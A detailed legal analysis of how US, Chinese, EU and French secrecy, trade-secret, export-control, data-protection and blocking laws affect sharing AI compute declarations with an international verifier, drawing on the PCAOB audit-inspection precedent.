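Company secrets can be harder to release than state secrets, because the President can't waive the law that protects them. The Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of the criminal code, applies to every federal officer and employee. It covers what they learn on the job about a company's trade secrets, processes, operations, apparatus or finances, which is broad enough to include the number of chips in a named developer's cluster. An official who discloses such information faces up to a year in prison and mandatory dismissal. Prosecutions are rare, but few officials will want to risk one.

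The Act forbids only disclosure that is "not authorized by law", and the Supreme Court explained what counts as law in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979). Chrysler, a government contractor, had filed reports on its employment of women and minorities. It sued over Labor Department regulations that allowed the public to see them. The Court held that an agency regulation can authorise disclosure under section 1905, but only if Congress has given the agency power to make such a rule and the agency has followed the proper procedure, which normally includes public comment. The Labor Department's rules did not qualify because they relied on an executive order about equal employment, and the Court could find no statute behind the order that dealt with disclosure.

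An executive order directing the Commerce Department to send company data to a verifier would probably fail for the same reason. The transfer could safely rest on a statute that permits it, a regulation under such a statute, or the company's consent. A treaty alone may also provide the authority, but this is less certain, and an implementing statute would avoid the question.

For the utilisation figures, which are the developer's secret as well as the cloud provider's, the government should get consent from both.

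#### Data collected under special statutes

Some collection laws add their own confidentiality rules. Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act, the statute behind the 2023 order, protects information that the President considers confidential or that the company asks the government to keep confidential. Anyone who wilfully discloses it faces a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. The government may release the information only if the President determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense".

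A President could make that determination for a declaration by arguing that an agreement which limits a rival's AI programme is good for national defence and will collapse without reports. The argument is reasonable, but the test is an odd fit for a routine quarterly filing, and the next President might refuse to make the same determination. Section 705 is also a temporary provision of the Act that Congress has to keep renewing. Reviving the 2023 approach would let the government collect data quickly, but sharing the data would be awkward.

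The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets a more favourable test, keeping licence applications and related records confidential unless the Commerce Secretary determines that release is in the national interest. But congressional committees can ask for the records, and a full committee can decide to release what it receives. A verifier's data can therefore become public through Congress even if the agencies promise confidentiality. Lau and colleagues report that on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records showing that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then. An AI agreement would probably treat such company-level figures as confidential.

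#### Intelligence for a United Nations body

If the verifier belongs to the United Nations system, section 3047 of title 50 also applies. It forbids the government to give US intelligence information to the UN or an affiliated organisation until the President certifies to Congress that procedures are in place to protect intelligence sources and methods. The President can waive this requirement by certifying in writing that the transfer is in the national security interest. The statute doesn't affect the declaration, because the developer's figures aren't intelligence. It matters when the United States suspects that another country has an undeclared data centre and wants to show the verifier a satellite image. The classification rules apply to the image even if the verifier is outside the UN system.

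### Sending information abroad under export control

Export controls bind companies and individuals in the United States and often abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian goods with military uses under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations. Restricted exports need a licence from BIS unless they qualify for a general exemption, which the regulations call a licence exception. A wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

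Most of the information in a compute declaration isn't controlled. The export regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means information required to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Knowing that 100,000 chips are in Texas doesn't help anyone build one, so that information isn't covered. Detailed chip designs and manufacturing methods are controlled, and some of the engineering that connects the chips may be too. An inspector's nationality matters even if nothing crosses a border, because showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country.

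In January 2025 the Biden administration created an export control specifically for the weights of the most advanced AI models. The Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the control, and a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed it (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

The US government has shown that it can restrict an AI model by letter. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the AI company Anthropic to get a licence before giving any "foreign person", wherever located, access to its Mythos or Fable models, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. The company couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Two weeks later, a second letter exempted certain trusted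 partners and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026).

Lutnick withdrew the restrictions on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for future models and to tell it about any malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Export controls thus led Anthropic to promise reporting that no federal statute required.

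Mayer Brown's lawyers consider the legal theory new in two respects. Commerce had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, and BIS had advised industry in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The letter's legal basis was a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia, yet it applied to every foreigner in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's statutory authority.

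A verifier can't plan around such letters, because the government doesn't publish them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce has sent similar private notices to chip exporters fairly regularly, although never one so broad. Suppose the agreement lets inspectors test a declared model by sending it questions over the internet. They could have tested Mythos 5 this way on 11 June but not on 13 June, and they would have learned why from the company's press statement. A legal check when the agreement was signed would not have revealed this obstacle.

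The regulations already contain a good solution. Within limits, Licence Exception GOV lets exporters supply many controlled items to the International Atomic Energy Agency, for nuclear safeguards, and to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, for its inspections, without applying for a licence for each routine shipment. BIS could add an AI verifier to the exception and cover technology and model access as well as equipment. That would take a regulation rather than an act of Congress, though BIS could later narrow the exception in the same way.

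The November rule has a side effect that could help verification. A new section of the regulations requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre in the world that gives Chinese-owned companies, or those from certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. If the chips in the worked example reach their peak speed with 16-bit numbers, each counts for 1,000 × 16 = 16,000 units, and the threshold is only 750 chips.

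National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that exporters should obtain and keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before it ships. BIS can demand records that the regulations require companies to keep, so it may be able to learn who rents large amounts of computing power abroad. It has no equivalent way to learn about the American developer in the example. Before BIS could pass the records to a verifier, it would still have to satisfy the Trade Secrets Act and the confidentiality rule in the 2018 Act.

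These records may not last. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to the regulations, and that it supported a bill that would have given it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. If a court agrees with the earlier view and strikes down the rule, the customer records could be lost too. Anyone who wants BIS to change the rule to help a verifier may also have to persuade officials at the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which BIS (2026) credits with writing it.

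### Personal data and users' messages

Declaring a covered run requires almost no personal data, but two federal laws should be checked before training data or deployment records leave a company.

The Justice Department's data security rule, in force since April 2025, binds American companies and individuals. It prohibits or restricts dealings that give China, Russia and a few other countries, or people and companies closely tied to them, access to bulk sensitive personal data about Americans. Bulk means health data on more than 10,000 people, for example, or the genomes of more than 100. The rule applies even if the data are encrypted or the names are removed. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

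The rule has broad exceptions that could apply to a treaty. It exempts the official business of the US government and transactions that are required or authorised by federal law or by an international agreement to which the United States is a party. It also applies mainly to commercial dealings such as data sales, supply contracts and employment, so a company's report to an official inspector may be outside it anyway. A drafter should still make sure that the AI agreement is legally binding, because a joint statement after a summit or an understanding about an incident channel might not qualify as an international agreement.

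Deployment logs raise a harder problem because the Stored Communications Act of 1986 may protect them. The Act prohibits companies that offer electronic messaging, or computer storage and processing, to the public from giving outsiders the contents of customers' communications. The exceptions include the customer's consent, a warrant, and an emergency that threatens someone's life. Users can sue a company that breaks the rule, and a user who wins gets at least $1,000. Lawyers can argue about whether the Act covers chatbots, but a company with 100 million users won't want to risk the lawsuits.

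The Act lets a company give account records, such as a customer's name and the times of use, to anyone except a "governmental entity", which it defines as a federal, state or local body in the United States. An AI company could therefore send a foreign verifier a list of its largest customers without breaking this Act, while the Commerce Department would need consent, a subpoena, a court order or another listed ground to get the same list. As a result, a cloud provider may find it easier to report directly to the verifier than through its own government, at least if its contracts allow it. However, this would be awkward for the government if it had to sign a declaration it had no right to read.

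The contents of prompts and answers are harder to disclose. The Act's exception for foreign governments that have a special agreement with the United States is for investigations of serious crime. If an AI agreement requires samples of what users typed, Congress has to amend the Act, or the company has to ask its users for consent in terms they can understand. Statistics are much easier to disclose. For example, a company can report that it refused 40,000 requests for help with weapons last month without revealing any of the requests.

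### What the public can obtain

The verifier's reports may come back to the United States, where anyone, including journalists and competitors, can request them from federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act does not apply to the international body or foreign governments. An agency has to release a requested record unless one of nine exemptions applies, and three of these cover most verification data.

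- Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. The classification order presumes that unauthorised disclosure of foreign government information harms national security, so the United States can usually protect another state's confidential declaration this way.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, if the statute meets certain conditions. The export licensing records that the 2018 Act keeps confidential are an example.
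- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential business information that the government obtained from someone outside it. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy.

Exemption 4 would easily cover the chip count that the developer filed in confidence. It wouldn't cover a figure that the developer has already announced to investors, which is one reason to check press releases before marking a page as secret. It also may not cover a conclusion that officials drew from their own satellite images, because no company supplied it.

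The exemptions allow an agency to withhold a record but don't by themselves forbid its release. Chrysler argued unsuccessfully in the same 1979 case that the Act gave it a right to stop disclosure. Any prohibition has to come from another law, usually the Trade Secrets Act. Under a 1987 presidential order, agencies normally notify a company before releasing its confidential data, which gives the company time to object and, if necessary, go to court.

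None of this controls what the verifier publishes abroad. If an employee of the international body leaks the developer's figures, the Trade Secrets Act doesn't apply, because that person isn't a federal official. The body may also be immune from suit in American courts. The US government therefore has to get the verifier to accept confidentiality duties before sending it the data.

### Who can permit each disclosure

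The table assumes that the government has obtained the item lawfully or that the company reports it directly. "Congress" means a statute that authorises the disclosure, or a regulation under such a statute.

| Data item | Main US laws that restrict it | Who can lift the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and owners | Trade Secrets Act; classification order for government chips | Company by consent, or Congress; President or agency head for classified entries |
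| Sites and power | Trade Secrets Act; classification order, including for compilations | Company by consent, or Congress; President or agency head for classified entries |
| Interconnection | Trade Secrets Act; export control for technical details | Company by consent, or Congress; BIS by licence or licence exception |
| Utilisation logs | Trade Secrets Act; Stored Communications Act if they identify customers | Cloud provider and customer by consent, or Congress |
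| Training compute | Trade Secrets Act; section 705(d) if collected under the Defense Production Act | Developer by consent, or Congress; the President must also decide under section 705(d) |
| Code | Fourth and Fifth Amendments; Trade Secrets Act; export control for some code | Developer by consent; Congress within constitutional limits; BIS for exports |
| Weights | Fourth and Fifth Amendments; Trade Secrets Act; export control if BIS restricts the model | Developer by consent; Congress within constitutional limits; BIS for exports |
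| Training data | Fourth and Fifth Amendments; Justice Department data rule; Trade Secrets Act | Owners by consent; Congress within constitutional limits; a binding international agreement, for the data rule |
| Evaluation results | Classification order for secret tests; Trade Secrets Act; export control if inspectors need model access | President or agency head; developer by consent, or Congress; BIS for access |
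| Deployment records | Stored Communications Act; Justice Department data rule | Users by consent, or Congress; a binding international agreement, for the data rule |
| US intelligence sent to a UN body | Classification order; section 3047 of title 50 | President, with a certification to Congress |

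## Checking the law of China, the European Union and host countries

Suppose a Chinese developer carries out the covered run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in Inner Mongolia instead of the United States, using 100,000 chips for 90 days. The Chinese government has to declare the run to an international body whose inspectors include Americans. Several Chinese laws could block the declaration, but most of them allow disclosure with the government's own approval. The lawyer therefore has to find out which office can approve each item and whether anything obliges it to.

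### China's State Secrets Law

The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) defines state secrets as matters that have a vital bearing on national security and interests, that officials have identified by a legal procedure, and that only a limited number of people may know for a given period. Besides defence, the categories include economic and social development, and science and technology, so a list of the country's largest AI data centres could fall under either of the last two. An item in one of these categories is a secret only if its release could harm national security or interests.

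The law binds state authorities and the armed forces as well as companies and citizens. A ministry, like a company, needs authority to declare a classified figure.

Foreign negotiators can't easily find out what China classifies. The national secrecy administration, alone or with other central bodies, lists what each field has to keep secret. It only has to publish these lists "within the relevant scope", which may not include the public. Under China's 2025 rules on classifying secrets, each list has a catalogue of specific items, with their level of secrecy, how long they stay secret and who may know them. Officials are supposed to classify as little as possible under these rules, but an outsider can't check whether they do. A drafter should ask China to confirm in writing, item by item, which entries in the proposed declaration it treats as secret.

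NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) prints the 2010 and 2024 Chinese texts side by side. One relevant change is the new Article 36, which requires agencies to protect data that become secret only when combined, much as American officials can classify a compilation of unclassified items. A quarterly register of every large computing cluster in China is an obvious candidate for this protection.

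The other change is to the statutory exception. Under the 2010 text, an agency that needed to give a state secret to a foreign partner had to get approval from the responsible central or provincial department and sign a confidentiality agreement with the recipient. Article 37 of the 2024 text requires only that the agency follow "relevant state provisions". The government can therefore write a special procedure for an AI verifier, and later change it, without asking the legislature to amend the law.

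An official who shares state secrets without approval risks prison. China's Criminal Law punishes anyone who unlawfully supplies them to a foreign organisation, normally with five to ten years. The sentence can be life in especially serious cases, or death if the crime does particularly grave harm to the country. Inspections of classified sites need separate approval, because the State Secrets Law forbids opening these sites to outsiders without it.

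China's secrecy law could help protect other countries' information, because state secrets include matters that China has promised foreign parties to keep confidential. If China received an American declaration in confidence, the declaration could become a Chinese state secret, and a Chinese official who leaked it could go to prison. American companies may find that criminal penalty more reassuring than a diplomatic promise.

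Article 64 adds a lower level of protection for "work secrets". These are facts that an agency produces or obtains in its work that aren't state secrets but would have some adverse effect if leaked. Agencies are to handle them under separate rules, and Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* notes that the term has no clear definition. According to Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?*, the rule targets government agencies and related entities rather than business in general, and a 2005 law already required civil servants to keep work secrets.

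A chip count could thus become harder to disclose when the government collects it. The count may be an ordinary business figure in the developer's files but become a work secret when a ministry puts it in a table. The developer could avoid this by reporting directly to the verifier, but it would then have to comply with the Data Security Law.

### Data for foreign authorities

A blocking statute forbids people and companies to give information to foreign authorities except through channels that their own government controls. Chen (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, classes Article 36 of China's Data Security Law as a blocking statute. The National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) bars organisations and individuals in China from providing data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body unless the competent authorities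 approve. Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021) notes that the ban covers multinational companies with operations in China.

The legislature removed an earlier condition that the foreign authority must have requested the data. Global Law Office (2021), a Chinese law firm, therefore concludes that the ban covers voluntary disclosure and even financial filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A company that breaks the rule faces a fine of up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000). If the consequences are serious, the fine can reach 5 million yuan and the company's business may be suspended.

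An international verifier may count as a "law enforcement body", depending on its role. The US Commerce Department probably does, because it punishes breaches of export rules. It is less clear that the term covers a technical body that only counts chips and reports to its members. Few companies will want to risk breaking the law to find out, so the agreement or a Chinese regulation should name the ministry that approves reports and let it approve a whole class of them in advance.

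Article 36 binds companies much more than it binds the state. It requires the competent authorities to handle foreign requests under China's treaties or on the basis of equality and reciprocity, so the government already has a legal basis for cooperating with a verifier. A company can't invoke those treaties to skip the approval it needs under Article 36. Article 38 does restrict state bodies, which may not divulge trade secrets and confidential business information learned in their work or "illegally provide" them to others. Disclosure with a proper legal basis should therefore be possible.

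Other rules apply to particular kinds of data, whoever receives them. A company needs a security assessment by China's internet regulator before it sends abroad "important data", meaning data whose misuse could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Under rules from March 2024, it doesn't have to apply for an assessment unless an authority has told it, or announced publicly, that its data are important. Data about the 100,000 chips may therefore be unrestricted until an authority decides otherwise. Measures on data risk assessment, in force since 20 August 2026, require holders of important data to assess their risks every year and allow regulators to check them.

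Code and methods can also need an export licence. In 2020 China added personalised recommendation technology to its catalogue of restricted exports, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok's algorithm. The Export Control Law of the same year forbids organisations and individuals to send export control information abroad if that may endanger national security. A company that explains to a verifier how it obtained its chips could break this rule. But the same article allows the government to exchange such information with other countries and international organisations under a treaty.

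### What Chinese regulators can already ask

Poe Zhao, who founded the publication Hello China Tech, told The Indian Express in September 2026 that most duties under China's AI rules depend on whether a company offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. If it does, it may have to file information and pass a security assessment before launch, and regulators can inspect its training data, data labelling and algorithms. The rules give no outside evaluator a continuing role inside a developer during training. China's newest safety framework recommends that developers validate safety while they train models, but it is only guidance.

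The developer in Inner Mongolia may therefore owe no report under these rules during the run. Zhao thinks that later releasing only the weights may not clearly count as a public service either. The binding measures of 2023 let regulators demand the source, size and type of the training data and an explanation of the algorithm, but they don't mention chips or FLOP. In practice a Chinese ministry could probably get those numbers by asking, but a declaration that has to be complete every quarter needs a firmer basis than such requests.

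As passed in 1990, China's law on concluding treaties requires the legislature's standing committee to ratify agreements that differ from Chinese laws. If the committee ratified an AI agreement with a clear duty to report, officials would have a strong argument that reporting is lawful. But the Foreign Relations Law of 2023 says that carrying out a treaty must not harm China's sovereignty, security or public interests. An official who wanted to refuse to report could cite that provision even after ratification.

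### The audit inspection dispute

China has once before let American inspectors see company records that it had long withheld on secrecy grounds. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges, including auditors abroad. Its inspectors read the auditors' work papers, such as contracts, bank confirmations and notes of interviews with managers, but they couldn't do so freely in mainland China or Hong Kong until 2022.

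Several Chinese rules made it harder for foreign regulators to obtain audit papers. The Accountant mentions a requirement that business records of transactions in China stay in the country, and secrecy and security laws that limited foreign access to work papers. The Securities Law, as revised in 2019, also forbids anyone to give documents about securities business to foreign parties without official approval. Skadden (2021) uses the term "gatekeeper laws" for rules under which an auditor can send its papers to the PCAOB only through the local regulator.

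These laws don't fully explain the refusal. In 2021 the PCAOB reported that Chinese authorities insisted on having a cooperation agreement in place first and on reviewing the papers before the inspectors did. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations* quotes the board as saying that it had faced similar legal requirements elsewhere and reached agreements with more than 20 foreign authorities. The board said China kept taking positions that prevented such an agreement from being completed or carried out.

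Congress responded with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of December 2020. The act required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB found for three years in a row that a foreign authority was blocking inspections of the company's auditor. The board made its first such finding about China in 2021. China Briefing's *US Securities Body Gains Full Access to Audit Records* estimates that hundreds of Chinese companies could have lost their American listings.

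On 26 August 2022 the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, signed a protocol with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) lists three conditions: the PCAOB alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, its staff would see complete papers and keep what they needed, and they could interview everyone involved. China's securities regulator emphasised different terms: the PCAOB would receive documents through Chinese authorities, Chinese officials would take part in the interviews, and personal information would go through a special procedure. The two accounts are compatible, and each government could tell its public that it had kept control of what mattered to it.

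The PCAOB then tested the protocol. More than 30 of its staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PricewaterhouseCoopers' Hong Kong firm. They chose eight audits of the types that China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned enterprises and companies in sensitive industries. They read thousands of pages, and the PCAOB says the Chinese authorities did not withhold or redact anything. To test document transfers, they requested one batch halfway through and another at the end, and both arrived on time. The PCAOB's inspection reports, published in May 2023, found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits.

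The inspections had consequences for the auditors, which shows that the inspectors had seen more than harmless papers. In November 2023 the board fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to the PCAOB's *All International Updates*. Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025) reported that in July 2025 the board revoked the registration of a Hong Kong firm over its audits of Luckin Coffee and two other companies.

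How well the access works today is less certain. In December 2025 a PCAOB board member said that inspectors had covered all the mainland and Hong Kong firms then auditing US-listed companies. Two months later SEC chair Paul Atkins told a Senate committee that the board's new members would examine whether access was really "robust". *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) reports that the new members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement. Atkins' reported remarks contain no example of a withheld document, and the 2022 finding of complete access still stood when he spoke.

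The timing is the most useful part of this history for an AI agreement, because the inspectors got the papers while the stricter 2010 version of the State Secrets Law and China's other restrictions were still in force. China used the approvals that its laws already provided for. This is good evidence that Chinese secrecy law can accommodate foreign inspection when the leadership wants it to. It is weaker evidence about military or technological secrets, because an auditor's papers may not have contained many.

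The most sensitive companies could also avoid future inspections by delisting. Two weeks before the protocol, five state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. The PCAOB could still inspect their past audits. An AI agreement can't let developers leave in this way, because the verifier most needs to see the run that a state most wants to hide.

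American leverage would probably be weaker too. The delisting law penalised Chinese companies that wanted American investors, and in December 2022 Congress shortened the period before delisting from three years to two. The nearest equivalent in AI is access to American chips, but Washington has kept chip controls out of its talks with Beijing, and it can't threaten to withhold chips it already refuses to sell. Chinese inspectors would also expect to see American data centres under an AI agreement, whereas the PCAOB didn't have to offer China similar access in return.

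Hong Kong made the audit compromise easier because Chinese officials could bring papers there and the Americans didn't have to work on the mainland. Inspectors counting chips, however, have to go where the chips are. Reviewing records in Hong Kong may also be less comfortable than before, since a 2024 law extended the protection of state secrets there.

### What the European Union can collect and pass on

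European law already requires more reporting about training compute than American federal law or China's generative AI rules. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. If the developer intends to put its model on the EU market, it must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, even if it trains the model elsewhere. The example run would reach the threshold on the third day, but the developer planned the run in advance, so the notice would probably be due before training started.

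The developer must also keep technical documentation, including training compute, training time and energy use, and show it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and ask for access to the source code. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

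The Commission's power to request additional information is for checking compliance with the AI Act, not a treaty. The Act doesn't require developers to report how many chips they own or where the chips are. It also doesn't cover most research and development before a model reaches the market, so a company that trains a model in Europe and uses it only internally may not have to notify the Commission.

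A separate EU rule fills part of the gap. Data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power, except those used only for defence or civil protection, must report their energy use and other figures to a European database every year. Only the totals are public, and figures for individual sites stay confidential. The 70-megawatt data centre housing the 100,000 chips would be far above the threshold, but the database wouldn't show which developer was using it.

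Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps apply the Act to protect trade secrets, source code, security interests and classified information when handling information collected under the Act. They may ask only for data that is strictly necessary to assess risks and exercise their powers, and they must delete it when they no longer need it. The duty to delete could prevent a verifier from comparing this year's declaration with one from three years ago.

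The same article makes an exception that lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators in non-EU countries where necessary, if a confidentiality arrangement guarantees adequate protection. The exchange must also follow any relevant international or trade agreements. An exchange with the US Commerce Department would fit this exception quite well. An international inspectorate would fit less easily, because the article mentions regulators of non-EU countries but not international organisations.

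The Union can solve that problem by concluding the AI agreement itself. Agreements that the Union concludes bind its institutions and member states and take precedence over ordinary EU legislation, including the AI Act. The AI agreement could name the verifier as a recipient of the data and set how long the verifier may keep it. An informal understanding between the Commission and a foreign government wouldn't have this effect.

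#### Military sites and Article 346

The Commission can't report information it isn't allowed to have. Under the EU Treaty, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state, and the AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the French armed forces train a model on their own chips, France would have to declare the run itself, or the run would go undeclared under the agreement.

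Under Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, no member state has to supply information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests. This protects a member from demands under the EU treaties, but it doesn't excuse a breach of another agreement that the member itself has signed.

The EU's Court of Justice has refused to read the words "it considers" as giving member states unlimited discretion. In *Commission v Finland* (2009), Finland had imported military equipment without paying customs duties into the EU budget and argued that the necessary reporting could expose secrets. The Court held that a member state must prove it needs the exception. It noted that the officials who handled the data were bound to secrecy and that the periodic declarations weren't detailed enough to harm Finland's security.

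The same reasoning would help with a compute declaration. A member state would find it hard to show that disclosing a range for its total number of civilian chips would endanger its security, especially if the Commission keeps the figure confidential. It would have a much stronger case for withholding the number of chips at a named military base.

#### Who would report for Europe

The Union has a good claim to negotiate and report on civilian models. The EU treaties give it exclusive power to conclude an international agreement that could affect common EU rules, and a duty to declare models above a compute threshold would overlap heavily with the AI Act. Member states would resist this if the agreement also covered defence sites or intelligence. The likely result is a mixed agreement, which both the Union and its member states sign, each for the matters it controls.

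Nuclear safeguards provide a working example. Under the European Atomic Energy Community, a sister organisation of the Union, the Commission collects accounts of civilian nuclear material from operators and passes reports to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The member states without nuclear weapons, along with the Community, are parties to a shared safeguards agreement with the agency. France, which has nuclear weapons, has a separate one. An AI agreement could divide the work similarly. The Commission would report developers' runs, and each member state would declare its own government sites or state openly that it has excluded them.

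Under a mixed agreement, the Commission and a national ministry could both leave out the same site. A commercial data centre that spends half its time on defence contracts might be missing from the Commission's list because part of its work is military, and from the ministry's because the building is civilian. The agreement should make one authority responsible for declaring each site, even if another supplies some of the facts.

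The table compares who would have to permit each disclosure in China and the EU.

| Data | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts, sites and power | Secrecy authorities if classified; the agency concerned for work secrets; the competent authority if a company reports to a foreign enforcement body | Company by consent; a Union agreement or new EU law for systematic reports |
| Training compute | As above | Commission, under a confidentiality arrangement or a Union agreement |
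| Code and weights | Commerce authorities for restricted technology; secrecy authorities if classified | Developer by consent, or a Union agreement; national export authorities for controlled technology |
| Training data and deployment records | Internet regulator for important data and large sets of personal data | Data owners by consent; a binding agreement with safeguards for personal data |
| Military sites and models | Military authorities | The member state concerned |

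### A data centre in France

The chips may be in a country that neither owns them nor trains the model. France wants such investment, and in February 2025 it announced plans for about €109 billion of private spending on AI, much of it on data centres. It also has one of the best-known blocking statutes.

Suppose an American cloud company installs the 100,000 chips near Paris, runs them through a French subsidiary and rents them to an American developer. The United States and China have an AI agreement to which France isn't a party, and the US government asks the cloud company for the chip count, the utilisation figures and the dates.

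A French law of 1968, strengthened in 1980, forbids people to give foreign public authorities economic, industrial or technical information that could harm France's sovereignty, security or essential economic interests. It applies to French citizens and residents, and to managers and staff of any company with an office or establishment in France, wherever they are when they disclose the information. An American executive of such a company could break the law by sending the information from Seattle. The penalty is up to six months in prison and a fine of €18,000.

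The law makes an exception for treaties and international agreements. But an agreement between the United States and China creates no rights or duties for France, so the company couldn't safely rely on it. The company's legal position would be much better if France had joined, because under the French constitution a ratified treaty takes precedence over a statute, provided that the other party applies it too. Parliament has to authorise ratification if the treaty changes matters that French law regulates by statute.

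Prosecutions under France's blocking statute are rare. In the best-known case, France's highest criminal court in 2007 upheld a €10,000 fine against a lawyer who had sought information for American litigation. The law has therefore done little to deter foreign courts. The US Supreme Court held in *Aérospatiale* (1987) that it doesn't stop American judges from ordering a company to produce evidence. France responded in 2022 by requiring companies to report foreign requests to an office in the economy ministry, which gives an opinion within a month. A favourable opinion on the chip count would give a company some protection, but if the company had to report the count every month, waiting for the opinion would leave it little time.

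EU law restricts the cloud company as well. Since September 2025, Article 32 of the EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from getting non-personal data held in the EU where this would conflict with EU or national law. A foreign order to hand over such data must generally be based on an international agreement with the EU or the member state, or meet a set of legal safeguards. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a similar rule for personal data. Utilisation logs without names would fall under the Data Act, and the list of engineers who started the jobs would fall under the GDPR.

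American law could require disclosures that a host country's law forbids. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over customer data they control when they receive a valid American order, even if the data are stored abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he couldn't guarantee that the company would never pass French data to the US government without French approval, although he said it had never happened. The CLOUD Act serves criminal investigations and wouldn't authorise routine treaty reports. But if Congress required reports on American-owned chips abroad and the host country forbade them, the cloud company would have to break one country's law.

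Even without a treaty, the new US rule on remote access to chips could cause a smaller conflict when an American exporter asks the French operator how it checks its customers. The operator may see this as an ordinary request from a supplier, but its lawyers should ask who will receive the records after the exporter.

The contract with the developer probably won't determine whether the provider may disclose the data. Cloud contracts usually allow a provider to disclose a customer's confidential data when the law or a binding order requires it. A treaty that no legislature has turned into domestic law may not count as either, and if the contract mentions only "applicable law", the parties can dispute which country's law that means. For verification, the contract should name the verifier as a permitted recipient, list the items it may receive and require the customer to cooperate with inspections.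 These terms would remove the developer's objection, but France could still object.

If the customer is Chinese, Chinese law may also restrict disclosure. Article 36 of the Data Security Law applies to data stored in China, so it does not cover logs that exist only on the French servers. If the customer copies them to Beijing, its staff there need approval before they send that copy to a foreign enforcement body, but the operator can still provide the original. The State Secrets Law, however, is not limited to data stored in China, and a Chinese state company may have to treat its use of the chips as secret wherever the chips are.

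France could solve much of this by joining the agreement or by signing a side agreement with the verifier. It would then declare the site, the number of chips and the power supply, which it can check on its own territory. The customer's home government would declare the training run, because it has authority over the developer. The verifier could match the two declarations by a shared site number. If the home government declares that a 90-day run near Paris used 9 million chip-days, but France has declared only 50,000 chips there, the two declarations can't both be right, because 50,000 chips supply only 4.5 million chip-days in 90 days.

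## Choosing the treaty clause on national law

Suppose a state has promised the other treaty members that it will report an item in its declaration, but a national statute forbids disclosing the item and the minister who could approve it refuses. Under international law, the state cannot use the statute as an excuse unless the treaty allows it to, so the drafter's choice of exceptions largely determines what each state may withhold.

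### The general rule

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out how states make, interpret and end treaties. Article 26 requires them to perform their treaties in good faith. Under Article 27, a state "may not invoke the provisions of its internal law as justification" for failing to perform a treaty, which prevents it from escaping its obligations by passing a conflicting law.

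The United States and France have never joined the convention, but Article 27 reflects customary international law, which binds them anyway. The rule applies to any written agreement that is binding under international law, whatever the governments call it, but not to political statements. A government that promises incident warnings in a joint communiqué and then withholds one has therefore not broken a treaty.

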